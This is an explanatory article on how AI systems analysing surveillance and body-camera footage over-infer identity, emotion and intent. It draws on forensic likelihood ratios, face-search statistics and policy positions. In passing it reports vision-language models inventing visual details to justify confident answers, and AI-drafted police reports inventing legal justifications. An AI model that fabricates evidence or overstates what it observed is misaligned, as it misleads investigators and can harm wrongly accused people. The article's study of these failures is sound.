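# How AI systems over-infer identity, emotion and intent from surveillance and forensic footage

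## What a recording can show and how AI systems read it

Police forces, shops and transport operators use artificial intelligence to read video from surveillance cameras. Some programs compare a face from the footage with a database of known faces. Others flag events that look abnormal or criminal. A newer kind, the vision-language model (VLM), takes images or video with a written question and answers in text. Much of the appeal is in saving labour, because cameras now produce far more video than people can monitor (Benschop, Meo and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluation of Vision-LLMs in Surveillance Video*).

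AI systems sometimes state conclusions that the footage does not support. They may name a person whose face is too blurred to recognise, attribute an emotion to someone with their back to the camera, or assign a motive to an act whose purpose the footage does not show. This is over-inference even if the conclusion happens to be true, because the recording did not provide adequate grounds for it.

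### Levels of claim

This example uses an invented, silent twenty-second clip from a camera high on a shop wall. The camera points down at an aisle and the exit, and the till is out of view. A figure in a dark hooded jacket, whose face is a pale blur, lifts a small box from a shelf, puts it in a shoulder bag and leaves.

| Level of claim | What the clip supports | What a stronger claim would need |
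|---|---|---|
| What is visible | A hooded figure puts a small box in a bag and goes out of the door | A sharper picture, to say what the box is |
| Who it is | Rough build and clothing, which fit many people | A clearer face, a bank card record, a witness who knows the person |
| What the person did | Carried the box out of the shop | Till records and a view of the till, to say that nobody paid |
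| What the person felt or meant | No conclusion: a thief and a forgetful customer can look alike here | The person's own account, messages, conduct before and after |
| Whether it was a crime | No conclusion | All of the above, and a court's application of the law of theft |

Forensic scientists have long sorted claims in a similar way. In 1998, Cook, Evett and colleagues set out a "hierarchy of propositions" with three levels: source, activity and offence. *Interpreting small quantities of DNA* traces the idea to a project at the British Forensic Science Service. A proposition is a statement that one side in a case asserts, and scientists weigh it against a rival. A University of Dundee teaching page, *Hierarchy of propositions*, gives typical pairs. At source level, the blood on the defendant's shoes came from the claimant or from someone else. At activity level, the defendant kicked the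 claimant or was not there when it happened. At offence level, the defendant assaulted the claimant or did not.

More facts about movement are not enough to establish that an activity was an offence. University of Dundee's *Activity level propositions* notes that a kick may be lawful in its context. The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence*, a guide for lawyers and expert witnesses, says that what is missing is "normative classification", by which the law classes a "tying" as an "assault" or a "robbery". *Evaluation of forensic genetics findings given activity level propositions* (Taylor, Kokshoorn and Biedermann, 2018) places intent, premeditation, excuses and justifications at this offence level. The jury usually decides questions at the offence level, while scientists address source and activity, a division of labour that *Forensic Science and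 How Statistics Can Help It* (2023) also describes.

Assessing software requires two levels beyond the three used in forensic science. One is what is visible, since a program can get even that wrong. The other is what the person felt or meant. Forensic scientists treat intent as part of the offence, but AI systems report feelings and motives as separate statements.

The levels are not ordered by difficulty. Seckiner, Mallett and colleagues (2018), in *Forensic Image Analysis*, applied the hierarchy to closed-circuit television (CCTV) and judged it robust for activity but weak for identity. The shop clip fits that pattern, since it is decent evidence that somebody carried a box out but poor evidence of who did.

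The error that worries forensic scientists most in this area is treating a finding as the answer to a higher-level question without the extra information needed to answer it. Sheila Wills, a former head of Ireland's forensic laboratory, told Taylor and colleagues that people widely mistake an answer to "who" for an answer to "who did it". Vague wording makes this mistake easier. Taylor and colleagues object to propositions such as "the person was in recent contact with the victim", which sound like claims about an activity when the scientist has only assessed whose DNA it is. Ordinary verbs cause a similar problem in descriptions of video, where "conceals" adds a purpose to the movement that "puts" describes.

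### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. In the notation of Taylor and colleagues:

LR = Pr(E | Hp, I) / Pr(E | Hd, I)

E is the finding, Hp the prosecution's proposition, Hd the defence's, and I the background circumstances. If a finding has a probability of 0.75 under the prosecution's account and 0.25 under the defence's, the ratio is 3. That does not make the prosecution's account three times as likely as the defence's. How likely each was beforehand matters too:

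posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) assigns the likelihood ratio to the expert and the prior odds to the judge or jury.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 90 in 100 thieves would look like the figure in the shop clip, and so would 60 in 100 customers who put the box in their bag and forgot to pay. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. If the prior odds of theft against forgetting were 1 to 4, they are now 1.5 to 4, so the clip raises the probability of theft only from 20 percent to about 27 percent. The same twenty seconds could give a ratio in the hundreds on whether the person carried the box out or left it on the shelf.

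Other footage is stronger evidence of intent. If the figure first tears off a security tag, the ratio rises, because few forgetful customers would do that. Video can therefore bear on intention, and each clip should be judged by how well it separates the particular explanations in dispute.

The Royal Statistical Society works through a case in which robbers tie a woman's wrists with a pair of tights. A DNA match to a suspect can produce a likelihood ratio in the millions or billions on the question of whose DNA it is. The suspect then says that he brushed against a woman's legs in a crowded pub that evening, and the victim confirms that a man touched hers. The match alone no longer helps to decide whether he tied the knot, though the amount of DNA and its position on the fabric still might. Similarly, a face match to a regular customer can place him in the shop without showing whether he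 stole anything.

### What a recording leaves out

Cameras and recorders discard much of the information in a scene before any AI system receives the file. Resolution, the number of pixels in the picture, sets the first limit. The UK government's *Forensic Image Comparison and Interpretation Evidence* (2016), now-archived guidance for prosecutors, shows a number plate about seven metres from a common CCTV camera, with some characters distorted enough to be mistaken for others. Enlarging such a picture only duplicates existing pixels.

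Seckiner and colleagues report rules of thumb that camera planners use for how large a person should appear on screen. A person should fill about 10 percent of the screen's height for an operator to detect them, 25 percent to follow their actions, 50 percent to recognise them and 100 percent to identify them. On this scale, a hooded figure at a quarter of the screen's height is large enough to follow but far too small to identify. These planning categories don't guarantee a result, because blur or bad light can spoil a large image too.

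Compression is a less obvious problem, because recorders shrink files by discarding information. *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026), from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), which writes consensus guidance for forensic examiners, explains how this works. Only some frames, called I-frames, hold a complete new picture. The frames in between store changes, and the player fills in the rest by copying or moving patches from neighbouring frames. A still from the shop clip could therefore contain a patch of hand or bag from a different moment, and a small change, such as fingers letting go of the box, might never appear. One common setting also keeps only about a quarter of the original colour information, so the file may not support a confident description of a jacket as navy.

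Recordings with a low frame rate can miss quick movements. Television standards run at 25 or about 30 frames a second, but surveillance recorders can store far fewer. At two frames a second, a gesture that takes a third of a second can fall between frames. Camera angle affects any judgement that depends on shape. CCTV usually looks down from above, whereas police take custody photographs face-on. According to the UK guidance, this means that two pictures of one person may differ and pictures of two people may become indistinguishable. Height is also uncertain. In a study cited by Seckiner and colleagues, the error for a person 168 centimetres tall ranged from 0.1 to 14.7 centimetres.

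Footage often has no sound, since a video file doesn't need an audio stream. In the shop, an assistant might have called out "take it, pay me tomorrow", and a silent clip would not include that. Every clip also leaves out what happened before and after it. Some cameras record only when something moves, so the footage may start after the exchange that would explain it.

*Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts such gaps into three types for its test of video models, ClueProbe. In a spatial gap, the answer is out of frame or behind something, like the till. In a perceptual gap, it is in view but too small or blurred, like the label on the box. In a temporal gap, it lies before or after the clip, like a payment ten minutes earlier. Better equipment narrows the perceptual gap, but closing the other two requires a different camera or another kind of record.

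SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Forensic Video Analysis* advises human examiners that "inconclusive" may be the only appropriate answer. The UK Forensic Science Regulator's notice *Image Enhancement and Image Comparison* (2019) adds that expertise in handling video does not by itself qualify someone to interpret what the video depicts.

### How face search works

A face search starts with an image of an unknown person and ends with a list of candidates. The software finds the face in a frame and crops it. A neural network then turns the crop into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The aim is for two photographs of the same person to produce vectors that are close together. Engineers call the stored vector a template. Templates are small; *Identification (1:N)*, documentation from the vendor Innovatrics, gives a size of 522 bytes for one of the company's toolkits. The database, or gallery,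 holds templates rather than pictures.

The program then compares the new template with each one in the gallery and gives each pair a similarity score, which measures how closely the two templates match. The score is often the cosine of the angle between the templates, written as vectors a and b. This is a·b / (|a| |b|), which equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. The program then sorts the gallery by score and returns the top of the list.

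A face search's threshold, the lowest score that counts as a match, determines whether the search can return nothing. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, distinguishes two modes in its tests of face search software. In "investigation" mode the threshold is zero, so the operator receives a ranked list of the nearest faces however poor the resemblance, even when the person sought is not in the gallery. In "identification" mode the threshold is higher, and a search may return no faces. A higher threshold provides a crude form of abstention, the practice of saying that the evidence cannot settle the question.

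Converting a face-comparison score into a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often pairs of images of the same person, and pairs of different people, reach that score when the images are of the same quality. Converting that ratio into a probability also requires prior odds, so a score of 0.92 does not mean a 92 percent chance that the faces belong to one person. Poor images make the likelihood ratio harder to estimate. NIST described searches in which the right person ranked first, but with a score so low that true and false matches were indistinguishable and a human had to decide.

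The International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a face recognition search result "a strong clue, and nothing more". The ACLU's *Police Say a Simple Warning Will Prevent Face Recognition Wrongful Arrests* quotes that advice and describes cases in which officers arrested the wrong person without adequate corroboration.

### How video anomaly detection works

Video anomaly detection systems flag events as abnormal or criminal. The older method trains a detector on labelled footage. UCF-Crime, a standard dataset, contains normal videos and videos of 13 classes of anomaly, including shoplifting and burglary. Training labels usually apply to whole videos, so the detector has to learn which segments contain the anomaly. It then scores each segment of new footage, and the operator sets the score that triggers an alarm.

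A detector designed this way learns to recognise footage that resembles videos somebody labelled "shoplifting", but many of the facts that would make an act shoplifting are not visible in the footage. Many of its class names are also offences, which sit at the top of the hierarchy, and these labels turn even a correctly detected movement into an accusation.

Benschop and colleagues tested a newer method that needs no special training. A VLM writes a short description of the video. A second program, which never receives the video, scores how strongly that description implies each label on a list, and the method picks the label with the highest score. If the labels are "shoplifting", "robbery", "fighting" and "normal", it picks one of the four even when the evidence for it is weak. It can answer "cannot tell" only if someone adds that label to the list. The result also depends heavily on wording.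 A description in which a man "conceals" a box suggests shoplifting in a way that "puts" would not.

These systems also make more obvious mistakes. Benschop and colleagues ran four small open models on RWF-2000, a set of clips labelled either fighting or normal. The share of normal clips wrongly flagged (the false positive rate) was 8.5 percent for VideoLLaMA-3-7B, 14 percent for NVILA-8B, 20.5 percent for Gemma-3 (4B) and 24.5 percent for Qwen-2.5-VL-7B. These 2025 results for small models are weak evidence of how the strongest systems of late 2026 perform.

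### How a vision-language model answers

A VLM usually works from a selection of a video's frames. When Zhang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, they gave it one frame per second, up to 32. Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) gave the smaller Qwen3-VL 8B sixteen evenly spaced frames in *TRAPSBench*, a test built on simulated physics scenes. At 25 frames a second, the twenty-second shop clip has 500 frames, so a model given one per second receives 20, or 4 percent. Sixteen frames spread evenly over a ten-minute recording are more than half a minute apart.

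An image encoder cuts each frame into small patches and converts them into tokens, numerical units that the model can process alongside the tokens for pieces of words. The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. If X stands for the frames, q for the question and t₁, t₂ and so on for the tokens of the answer, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

Pr(t | X, q) = Pr(t₁ | X, q) × Pr(t₂ | t₁, X, q) × Pr(t₃ | t₁, t₂, X, q) × …

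Each token depends on the frames, the question and the words already written. The formula does not distinguish a word that the frames support from one that is only likely given the earlier words.

The question "Why did he do it?", asked about the shop clip, presupposes that the figure is a man, that he did something that needs explaining, and that the explanation is available. In ordinary text, a reason tends to follow a "why" question, so "To avoid paying" is a natural continuation for a model. "The video does not show his reasons" may well be less likely unless training or the prompt has made it more probable. ClueProbe tags its "why" questions separately because they invite commonsense explanations that go beyond the video. Pramono and colleagues likewise found that their models had a strong prior toward answering, whatever the quality of the evidence, unless the prompt explicitly allowed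 "I don't know".

In such cases, the model often justifies its answer with visual details that the video does not contain, which is worse than a weak deduction from real ones. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models and found that 87 to 99 percent, depending on the model, relied on invented details.

Fluent text makes this hard to catch. A model might describe the shop clip like this: "A man in a dark hoodie nervously glances around, conceals a product in his bag and slips out without paying." The hoodie and the bag are in the frames. "Man" is a guess from build and clothing. "Glances around" may rest on two stills, a second apart, in which the hood points different ways. "Nervously" describes a feeling, "conceals" and "slips out" imply a purpose, and "without paying" concerns a till that the camera never covered. The description presents all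 of this in the same tone and doesn't mark where observation ends, whereas a face search at least shows its user a score and several rival candidates.

### Over-inference and misperception

Misperception means getting wrong what is visible, such as mistaking a snack bag for a gun, or reporting that the figure took the box from the top shelf when the footage clearly shows the bottom one. A second viewer can catch it by looking, and a sharper camera, more frames or a better image encoder may prevent it. Over-inference can persist despite all of those improvements, because even a flawless recording of the aisle doesn't show whether the figure paid at the till.

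The two can occur together, as when a program mistakes a phone for a pistol and reports an armed robbery. To tell them apart, Zhang and colleagues first check whether a model uses the visible evidence, for instance by removing the video and seeing whether its accuracy falls. They then check whether its answers become more cautious when there is less evidence. A model can pass the first check and fail the second, and more training in recognising objects would not obviously help it.

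An AI system can avoid over-inference without refusing to answer. Zhang and colleagues call a question "guessable" when the video doesn't show the answer but contains a clue, verifiable by another viewer, that narrows it to a few candidates. For these questions, they want the system to guess and state its uncertainty. If the box in the shop clip is the size and colour of the phone chargers on the same shelf, "probably a phone charger" is a fair answer to the question of what went into the bag. "Probably a thief" is an unsupported guess even with the hedge, because the clip contains no such clue for it.

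## Four views on how far a system's conclusions should go

Researchers, police forces, security companies and civil liberties groups have argued for roughly four positions on what a system should conclude. The first is to report only what is visible, without saying even "probably a phone charger". The second is to outlaw certain inferences. The third is to flag anything suspicious, such as "possible theft", for a person to judge. The fourth is to give hedged conclusions with a measured error rate. These positions overlap, and several of the documents below support more than one.

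### Describe only

Holders of this view want software to list visible acts and leave blame and motive to people. Max Gonzalez Saez-Diez, who helped build a Princeton benchmark of police video, makes this distinction in Princeton Engineering's *AI tools can miss the mark on police bodycam footage*. He says a model might report a fight, a gun or a civilian running away, "But figuring out who's to blame? I think that's a human problem". A more accurate model would miss fewer guns, but blame would still depend on the law and on events outside the footage.

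Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, turned this view into instructions for AI models. The two University of Surrey researchers tested AI pipelines that convert police body-camera video into a timed list of events, using 27 public UK recordings totalling 118 minutes. In their prompt, they told the three general-purpose models not to infer intent, guilt, legality, identity or mental state, and to report uncertainty when something was unclear or off-screen.

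The human annotators worked under a similar rule. In two of the recordings, officers restrain someone who turns out to be the victim. Annotators could record only a restraint until the footage itself revealed the mistake, for example when an officer said so. After that, they could write "victim mistaken for a suspect."

The main argument for such strictness is that other people can check a description. If a report says that an officer fired a Taser at 2:14, a defence lawyer can open the file at 2:14 and look. The lawyer couldn't confirm "he meant to provoke them" by looking at any frame. Mustafa and Husain want every claim tied to a stretch of footage so that the people in it can contest the claims made about them.

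*Visual Timelines of Police Encounters in Body-Worn Camera Footage* (Srbinovska, Martin and colleagues, 2026) allows a system to conclude even less. The team, which includes an employee of the Rochester Police Department in New York, cut video into ten-second windows and labeled each one for its setting and its amount of motion. Annotators who could not see enough chose "low visibility" or "unknown". They chose "low visibility" for 82 of 428 windows, or 19 percent. Without that option they would have had to guess, and the model would have learned from their guesses.

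Forensic image examiners follow a comparable practice. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Content Analysis* (2024) lists typical questions for an examiner: what happened in the scene, what an object is, where the scene is, and how the recording system affects the picture. None concerns why somebody acted. In New Jersey, investigators who narrate video to a jury may likewise offer "objective, factual comments but not subjective interpretations", according to a state supreme court passage quoted on the law-firm site Scarinci Lawyer. One order published by New Jersey Courts forbids witnesses to name the colour of a vehicle in a video but lets them point out lighter and darker areas.

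But few useful descriptions are free of inference. Srbinovska and colleagues, for example, define the motion label "foot pursuit" as sustained fast forward motion, so an officer sprinting to help an injured child would get that label too. The Surrey list of event types includes "assault on officers", which is close to a criminal charge.

Models also get plain descriptions wrong. The recording did not support 13.6 percent of the events listed by the best pipeline that Mustafa and Husain tested. That figure includes duplicate entries as well as events that the footage does not show, so it does not measure over-inference alone. A human would still have plenty to check under a describe-only rule.

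### Prohibit some inferences

Supporters of prohibition want a legal ban, at least on claims about emotion and criminal disposition, because a developer can drop a describe-only rule by editing a prompt. The European Union's AI Act already bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons, and bans predicting whether a person will offend based solely on profiling or personality traits. R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* lists a U.S. bill that deals with identity, Representative Donald Beyer's H.R. 9954, which would stop federal agencies, and any local force that takes a particular federal grant, from running face recognition or other remote biometric surveillance on body-camera footage.

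One argument for such bans is that the inference is unsound. Suppose that honest and dishonest shoppers look nervous equally often. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the word "nervous" in a report should not change a guard's opinion of a shopper. In practice, the guard may well watch that shopper more closely or stop them at the door. The output can therefore do harm despite having no value as evidence, even if it is worded as "possibly nervous".

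The other argument is that the inference is too intrusive, however accurate it is. For someone who objects on these grounds, a camera that correctly read the fear or anger of every passer-by would be worse than one that guessed. If emotion recognition becomes reliable, only people who rely solely on the first argument should change their minds.

Unequal power makes intrusion worse. Mustafa and Husain point out that police hold the footage, the software's outputs and the logs, while defendants and complainants see them only through disclosure. An official-looking event label can make a contested police account appear objective. For similar reasons, even the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that wants police to analyse far more of their video, recommends restricting face recognition at protests.

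Supporters of bans also doubt that softer rules work. The ACLU complained that officers had made wrongful arrests despite warnings on face search results. A ban on a feature is easier to enforce than an instruction to treat its output with care, because an inspector only has to check whether the feature exists.

In a similarly categorical brief to the state's supreme court, the organisation's New Jersey branch argued that people without firsthand knowledge of the events in a video should not give lay opinions about it (ACLU of New Jersey, 2023). The court instead chose the narrower limits described above, which allow focused, factual answers. The brief was about human witnesses, not software, but a program that has only the recording is in much the same position as a detective who has only watched it.

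The weak point of a ban is its definitions. A vendor barred from reporting "angry" can report "aggressive posture" and sell the same product to the same customers. A law against all claims about mental states could also block good inferences, such as inferring intent from a torn-off security tag. The EU provisions avoid that problem because they do not ban inferences about the purpose of a particular act.

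### Flag and let a person decide

People who favour flagging point out that much footage is never watched. In a year-long London trial that Mustafa and Husain cite, 814 officers recorded 12,212 hours of video, which would take one person about seven working years to view. New York's police record nearly five million videos a year, and the court-appointed monitor who oversees them can review a couple of thousand, according to Vital City's *Use AI to Analyze Bodyworn Camera Footage*. That is about one video in 2,500. R Street Institute notes that an hour of footage takes more than an hour to review, because reviewers pause, rewind and take notes.

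Without a flawed alert, therefore, often nobody would review the footage at all, and a missed assault harms its victim. Some researchers who build these systems worry most about omissions. In *BodyCam-VQA*, Gupta, Alex and colleagues (2026), a team from Worcester Polytechnic Institute and the body-camera maker Axon, complain that current vision-language models often overlook important forensic details. To address this, they use a second model to generate probing questions about the video. In *EgoPolice*, Gonzalez Saez-Diez, Chung and colleagues (2026) likewise present their benchmark as groundwork for finding events that a person should then review.

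A little arithmetic shows why a supporter of flagging can tolerate many false alarms. Let p be the probability that a clip shows an assault, M the harm of missing one, and L the cost of a needless look. Flagging is worthwhile when

p × M > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (L + M)

If missing an assault is 99 times as bad as a needless look at a clip, the system should flag every clip with more than a 1 percent chance of showing an assault. Most of its flags could then be wrong without making it a bad system. But this threshold assumes that a false flag leads only to a needless look. If a guard detains people as soon as the alert sounds, false flags also lead to wrongful detentions, and the threshold has to be much higher.

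#### The New York body-camera analysis

The most detailed evidence for flagging comes from New York, where a federal court found in 2013 that the city's stop-and-frisk practices violated the constitution. A stop is an encounter in which the person is not free to leave. Officers must now file a report whenever they stop someone, but many do not. An earlier study, in which retired judges reviewed footage, found no report for about one in four people stopped, even in encounters that officers had labelled as stops.

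Researchers at Michigan, UC Davis and Stanford then asked whether software could find stops that officers had logged as casual encounters. The court's monitor, Denerstein (2026), filed the researchers' report in April. Axon's speech recognition transcribed the soundtracks, and the researchers trained models on the transcripts alone, using 2,858 encounters that retired judges or the monitor's team had already assessed. The models learned which phrases were associated with a stop.

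The models separated properly documented stops from low-level encounters with 91.0 percent accuracy, on test sets where guessing would score 50 percent. Their accuracy was 72.9 percent when separating unreported stops from genuine low-level encounters, and 71.6 percent when separating unconstitutional stops from constitutional ones.

The best argument for using such models is that sorting cases by score can help auditors find more unreported stops in the same number of reviews. In one of the monitor's audit samples, the quarter of cases that the model ranked highest contained over half of the unreported stops, while a random quarter would contain about a quarter of them. Auditors who reviewed only the highest-ranked quarter would still have missed a large minority.

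Nobody should treat a flag as a finding, because real stops are rare among the encounters being screened. The retired judges' study found a stop in about 3 percent of encounters that officers had logged as low-level. If the model classified 72.9 percent of both stops and non-stops correctly, then in 1,000 low-level encounters it would flag about 22 of the 30 stops and 263 of the other 970, so roughly one flag in 13 would be correct. It would be wrong to discipline an officer on that basis, but auditors who watched the flagged clips would find stops at more than twice the rate they would by picking clips at random, and watching only the highest-scoring clips should improve that rate further. The researchers concede in Vital City that their accuracy rates leave "plenty of false positives and negatives", and they propose the models only for narrowing the pool.

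Sorting can also reveal patterns. The models rated low-level encounters with Black and Hispanic people as 5 to 11 percentage points more likely to be stops than comparable encounters with other people. Among recordings of searches that officers had documented as consensual, only 12.7 percent contained the word "consent". Officers often asked "do you mind if I check?", and some people who answered "no" meant to refuse. Software that took every "no" as permission would record those refusals as consent.

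Transcripts omit where officers stood and whether they blocked the person's path, and the report says its language patterns "do not, on their own, establish officers' intent". Nicholas Camp, one of the researchers, says in the University of Michigan's *What can AI tell us about NYPD street stops?* (2026) that the recordings give a far clearer picture than written police reports. Much of that clarity comes from speech, which silent shop footage lacks. The New York tool also flags officers, and a false flag wastes some of an auditor's time. When a shop's system wrongly flags a customer, the customer may suffer the consequences.

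#### What vendors say

Some vendors claim much more than the New York researchers do. In *VLM Reasoning*, Farronato (2026), chief marketing officer of the security company Ambient.ai, writes that purpose-built models do better than general ones by "interpreting intent and context". For example, he says the right model evaluates whether a person running down a corridor is fleeing a threat or hurrying to a meeting.

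The complaint behind this pitch is reasonable. Older motion detectors raised alarms for wildlife and shifting sunlight, and guards learned to ignore the alarms. Farronato contrasts someone loitering by a restricted fence at two in the morning with an employee walking the same path at a shift change. But the hour, the place and the staff rota already distinguish the two cases, so a guess about intention adds little. Farronato reports a cut of more than 95 percent in false alarms but gives no figure for how often the product identifies intent correctly or how many real incidents it misses. The number of missed incidents matters because a system can reduce false alarms just by raising fewer alarms.

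Police forces are already buying milder products. A representative of Truleo, whose software analyses body-camera sound and flags unprofessional behaviour, told R Street Institute that 30 US departments use it. Logan Seacrest, a co-author of the institute's report, warns in A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* that software can mistake a suspect's sarcasm for full cooperation. He adds that AI systems have invented legal justifications in tests of AI-drafted police reports. He still favours the technology, as long as people make the final judgments about arrests and force. It is uncertain whether that saves any labour. Mustafa and Husain, who would require verification of every output that enters a record, say this "may shift rather than remove the review burden".

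### Graded conclusions

Forensic statisticians object to describing footage without interpreting it because this discards information. If a report records only that a shopper removed a plastic tag, readers will still draw some inference, and they have to judge how much the act matters, usually without knowing how often forgetful customers do the same. On this view, an examiner or a well-tested system should state the inference and its strength, give the visible evidence for it, and report how often such statements have proved wrong.

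*Embedding Aggregation for Forensic Facial Comparison* (2023) describes two kinds of verbal scale for comparing faces. On the first, an examiner might say it is "highly likely" that two images show the same person, but this requires prior odds that the examiner seldom knows. The second expresses a likelihood ratio, in line with the approach of Taylor and colleagues and the Royal Statistical Society. *Forensic Facial Recognition Risk Management Workflow* (2026) includes likelihood ratios in a procedure for police use of face recognition.

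Researchers can also score a system that gives graded answers. A common measure is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-person pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-person pairs]

Lower Cllr values are better, and a system that always gives a ratio of 1, which favours neither conclusion, gets a Cllr of 1. If a system gives a ratio of 1,000 to two different people, the term for that pair is about 10. If it gives them a ratio of 2, the term is about 1.6. Cllr therefore penalises confident errors much more heavily than cautious ones, but a system cannot score well by always giving a ratio of 1. *Improving the evidential value of low quality face images with aggregation* reports better Cllr on CCTV stills after combining data from several images of the same person, which suggests that poor footage can yield a usable graded answer where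 one frame would not.

Experts already present hedged conclusions about objects in court. Expert Witness Profiler's *Forensic Expert Was Allowed to Opine on the Objects Purported Visible Shape* describes a case in which a judge allowed a qualified video analyst to call a "long and dark object" "consistent with being a long weapon or rifle". The analyst explained which visible features supported this conclusion and didn't overcommit. But "consistent with" doesn't indicate how strongly the footage supports the conclusion, and a pool cue might be consistent with the same pixels. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) advises examiners to expect the question "what is the error rate?" and to acknowledge the limits of their statistics, or the lack of a suitable statistical model.

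Some results suggest that AI can assess even legal conclusions when it has the right material. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi trained a language model on 41,332 police stops that attorneys had coded as legal or illegal. It identified illegal stops with 88 percent accuracy, and its confidence was well calibrated, meaning that about 70 percent of the stops it rated 70 percent likely to be illegal were illegal. However, the model read officers' written accounts, which usually give the reasons for the stop. The shop clip contains no such account. Among VLM researchers, the ClueProbe team takes a compatible position, since it wants models to guess when a visible clue narrows the answer.

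Measuring an error rate requires cases with known answers, which are hard to collect for intent. Nobody has filmed a representative sample of thieves and forgetful customers and then learned for certain what each intended. Researchers have to use convictions, confessions or somebody's opinion instead. In the New York judges' study, even the two judges on a panel often disagreed about an encounter, and a third had to break the tie. A model trained on judges' opinions can at best learn what judges tend to conclude.

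### The shop clip in four reports

The reports below use invented times, and the likelihood ratio comes from the made-up numbers in the earlier example of thieves and forgetful customers.

| View | Report |
|---|---|
| Describe only | "0:05, a person in a dark hooded jacket takes a small box from a shelf. 0:08, the person puts it in a shoulder bag. 0:16, the person leaves. Face unclear. Till not in view." |
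| Prohibit some inferences | "A person put a small box in a bag and left. Payment unknown. This system does not assess emotion or criminal disposition and has not run a face search." |
| Flag and let a person decide | "Possible unpaid item. Watch 0:05 to 0:16 and check the till records before approaching anyone." |
| Graded conclusions | "Very strong support for the person carrying the box out rather than leaving it. Weak support for theft over forgetting to pay (likelihood ratio about 1.5). The clip does not show whether the person paid. Item probably a phone charger, judging by its size, its colour and the stock beside it." |

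A busy manager would probably find the flag most useful and the description least useful. But the flag is the only report that mentions theft without stating how weak the evidence is. The graded report does state this, but readers could easily take a ratio of 1.5 to mean "more likely than not", although theft remained the less likely explanation in the earlier example. The graded report would also need an error rate from tests on similar clips to meet its own standard. The prohibition report could include the same alert as the flag, since a ban on claims about emotion and disposition still allows a request to check the till.

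### Where the views disagree about facts

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how many needless stops at the door are acceptable to prevent one assault. Much of the rest is about factual questions that researchers can test.

One open question is how much footage reveals. If faces and movements reliably distinguished guilty people from innocent ones, the case against unsound inferences would fail and the case for graded conclusions would be stronger. Agencies may already expect too much of video. *Producing and interpreting body-worn video* (2026) notes that body-worn video is commonly assumed, in its official uses, to be an objective record. Mustafa and Husain caution that an event fully supported by the recording is "faithful to the record, not necessarily to what happened".

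People also disagree about which way models err. Supporters of flagging worry that models will fail to report real incidents, and some tests have found a "normality bias", a tendency to call abnormal events normal. Critics worry that models will infer guilt the footage doesn't support. A model could make both errors, depending on the clip and the question, and a prompt that reduces one might increase the other.

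Flagging depends heavily on reviewers. If they tend to approve whatever the system says, a false flag does much more harm than wasting a reviewer's time, and the calculation that justified a 1 percent threshold no longer applies. Describe-only systems share some of this risk. Mustafa and Husain did not test reviewers, and they warn that attaching a time reference to a wrong claim can make the claim look checked.

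If developers can train a model to claim no more than the evidence supports, software could give graded conclusions with some safety, and the case for banning unsound claims would weaken. But if the trained model overclaims when a user rephrases the question, a fixed list of permitted labels is the better protection.

The law is also unsettled, because most of its rules were written for people. The New Jersey Supreme Court (2023) held that a detective should not have told jurors that a video showed the defendant turning and firing a weapon. The judge in the rifle case let a qualified expert describe a dark shape. A VLM that writes "the man turns and fires" lacks both the detective's knowledge of the case and the expert's credentials, and an investigator may read its sentence long before a judge rules on it.

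## What a face match from footage says about identity

A face search measures resemblance, which is not enough to identify someone. A detective also needs to know how many faces the software compared, how often it confuses strangers in pictures of that quality, and how likely the culprit was to be in the database. In recent cases in Florida, North Dakota and England, police arrested people who lived a hundred miles or more from the crime after a search returned their photographs, and later released them.

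### What "93 percent" measures

In December 2023, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office in Florida ran a face search for an officer in a neighbouring force. That officer's notes record "a 93% match on facial features" to Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers. Dillon is now suing, and his lawyers argue in the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) that the 93% figure is not a probability.

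Each vendor chooses its own scale for the score. Some products show a percentage and others a number from zero to 1,000, so the same comparison might appear as 93 percent in one program and 930 in another. People are more likely to mistake the score for a probability when it appears as a percentage.

A list of candidates shows why a match score cannot be read as the probability that a candidate is the person in the picture. Suppose a search returns four different people with scores of 93, 92, 90 and 89 percent. Only one person is in the picture, so the probabilities for the four cannot add up to more than 100 percent, but these scores add up to 364. A reader who receives only the top score cannot notice this. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant never told the officer how many other candidates the search had returned or what they had scored.

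What a score means also depends on the quality of the pictures. If both photographs are clear, two different people might almost never score as high as 93, so that score would be strong evidence that the photographs show the same person. With a poor still, the scores of true and false matches can overlap, as NIST found in its tests, and a 93 is then much weaker evidence.

### How many wrong faces to expect

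If the software returns every face above a threshold, a short formula gives the average number of innocent people on the list:

expected false candidates = N × f

N is the number of faces in the database. The false match rate, f, is the chance that pictures of two different people score above the threshold. Take an invented program with a false match rate of one in a million, and a database of 20 million people:

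20,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 20

A program that confuses two strangers once in a million comparisons sounds close to perfect, yet each search would return about 20 innocent people.

The likelihood ratio gives the chance that any one of them is the culprit. Suppose that the program finds the culprit 90 percent of the time when he is in the database, and that there is an even chance that he is in it. Before the search, that half chance is spread over 20 million people, so the prior odds for each are about 1 to 40 million. The likelihood ratio for a match is 0.9 divided by 0.000001, or 900,000. Then:

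posterior odds = 900,000 × 1/40,000,000 = 0.0225

That is odds of about 1 to 44, or a probability of 2.2 percent. Counting the people returned gives the same answer. A search returns an average of 0.45 culprits (half of 0.9) and 20 innocent people, so culprits make up 2.2 percent of the 20.45 people returned.

The likelihood ratio of 900,000 is very strong evidence by forensic standards. It falls short here only because the search started with so many people. In the table, only the number of faces changes, while the program, the threshold and the 50% chance that the culprit is in the database stay the same.

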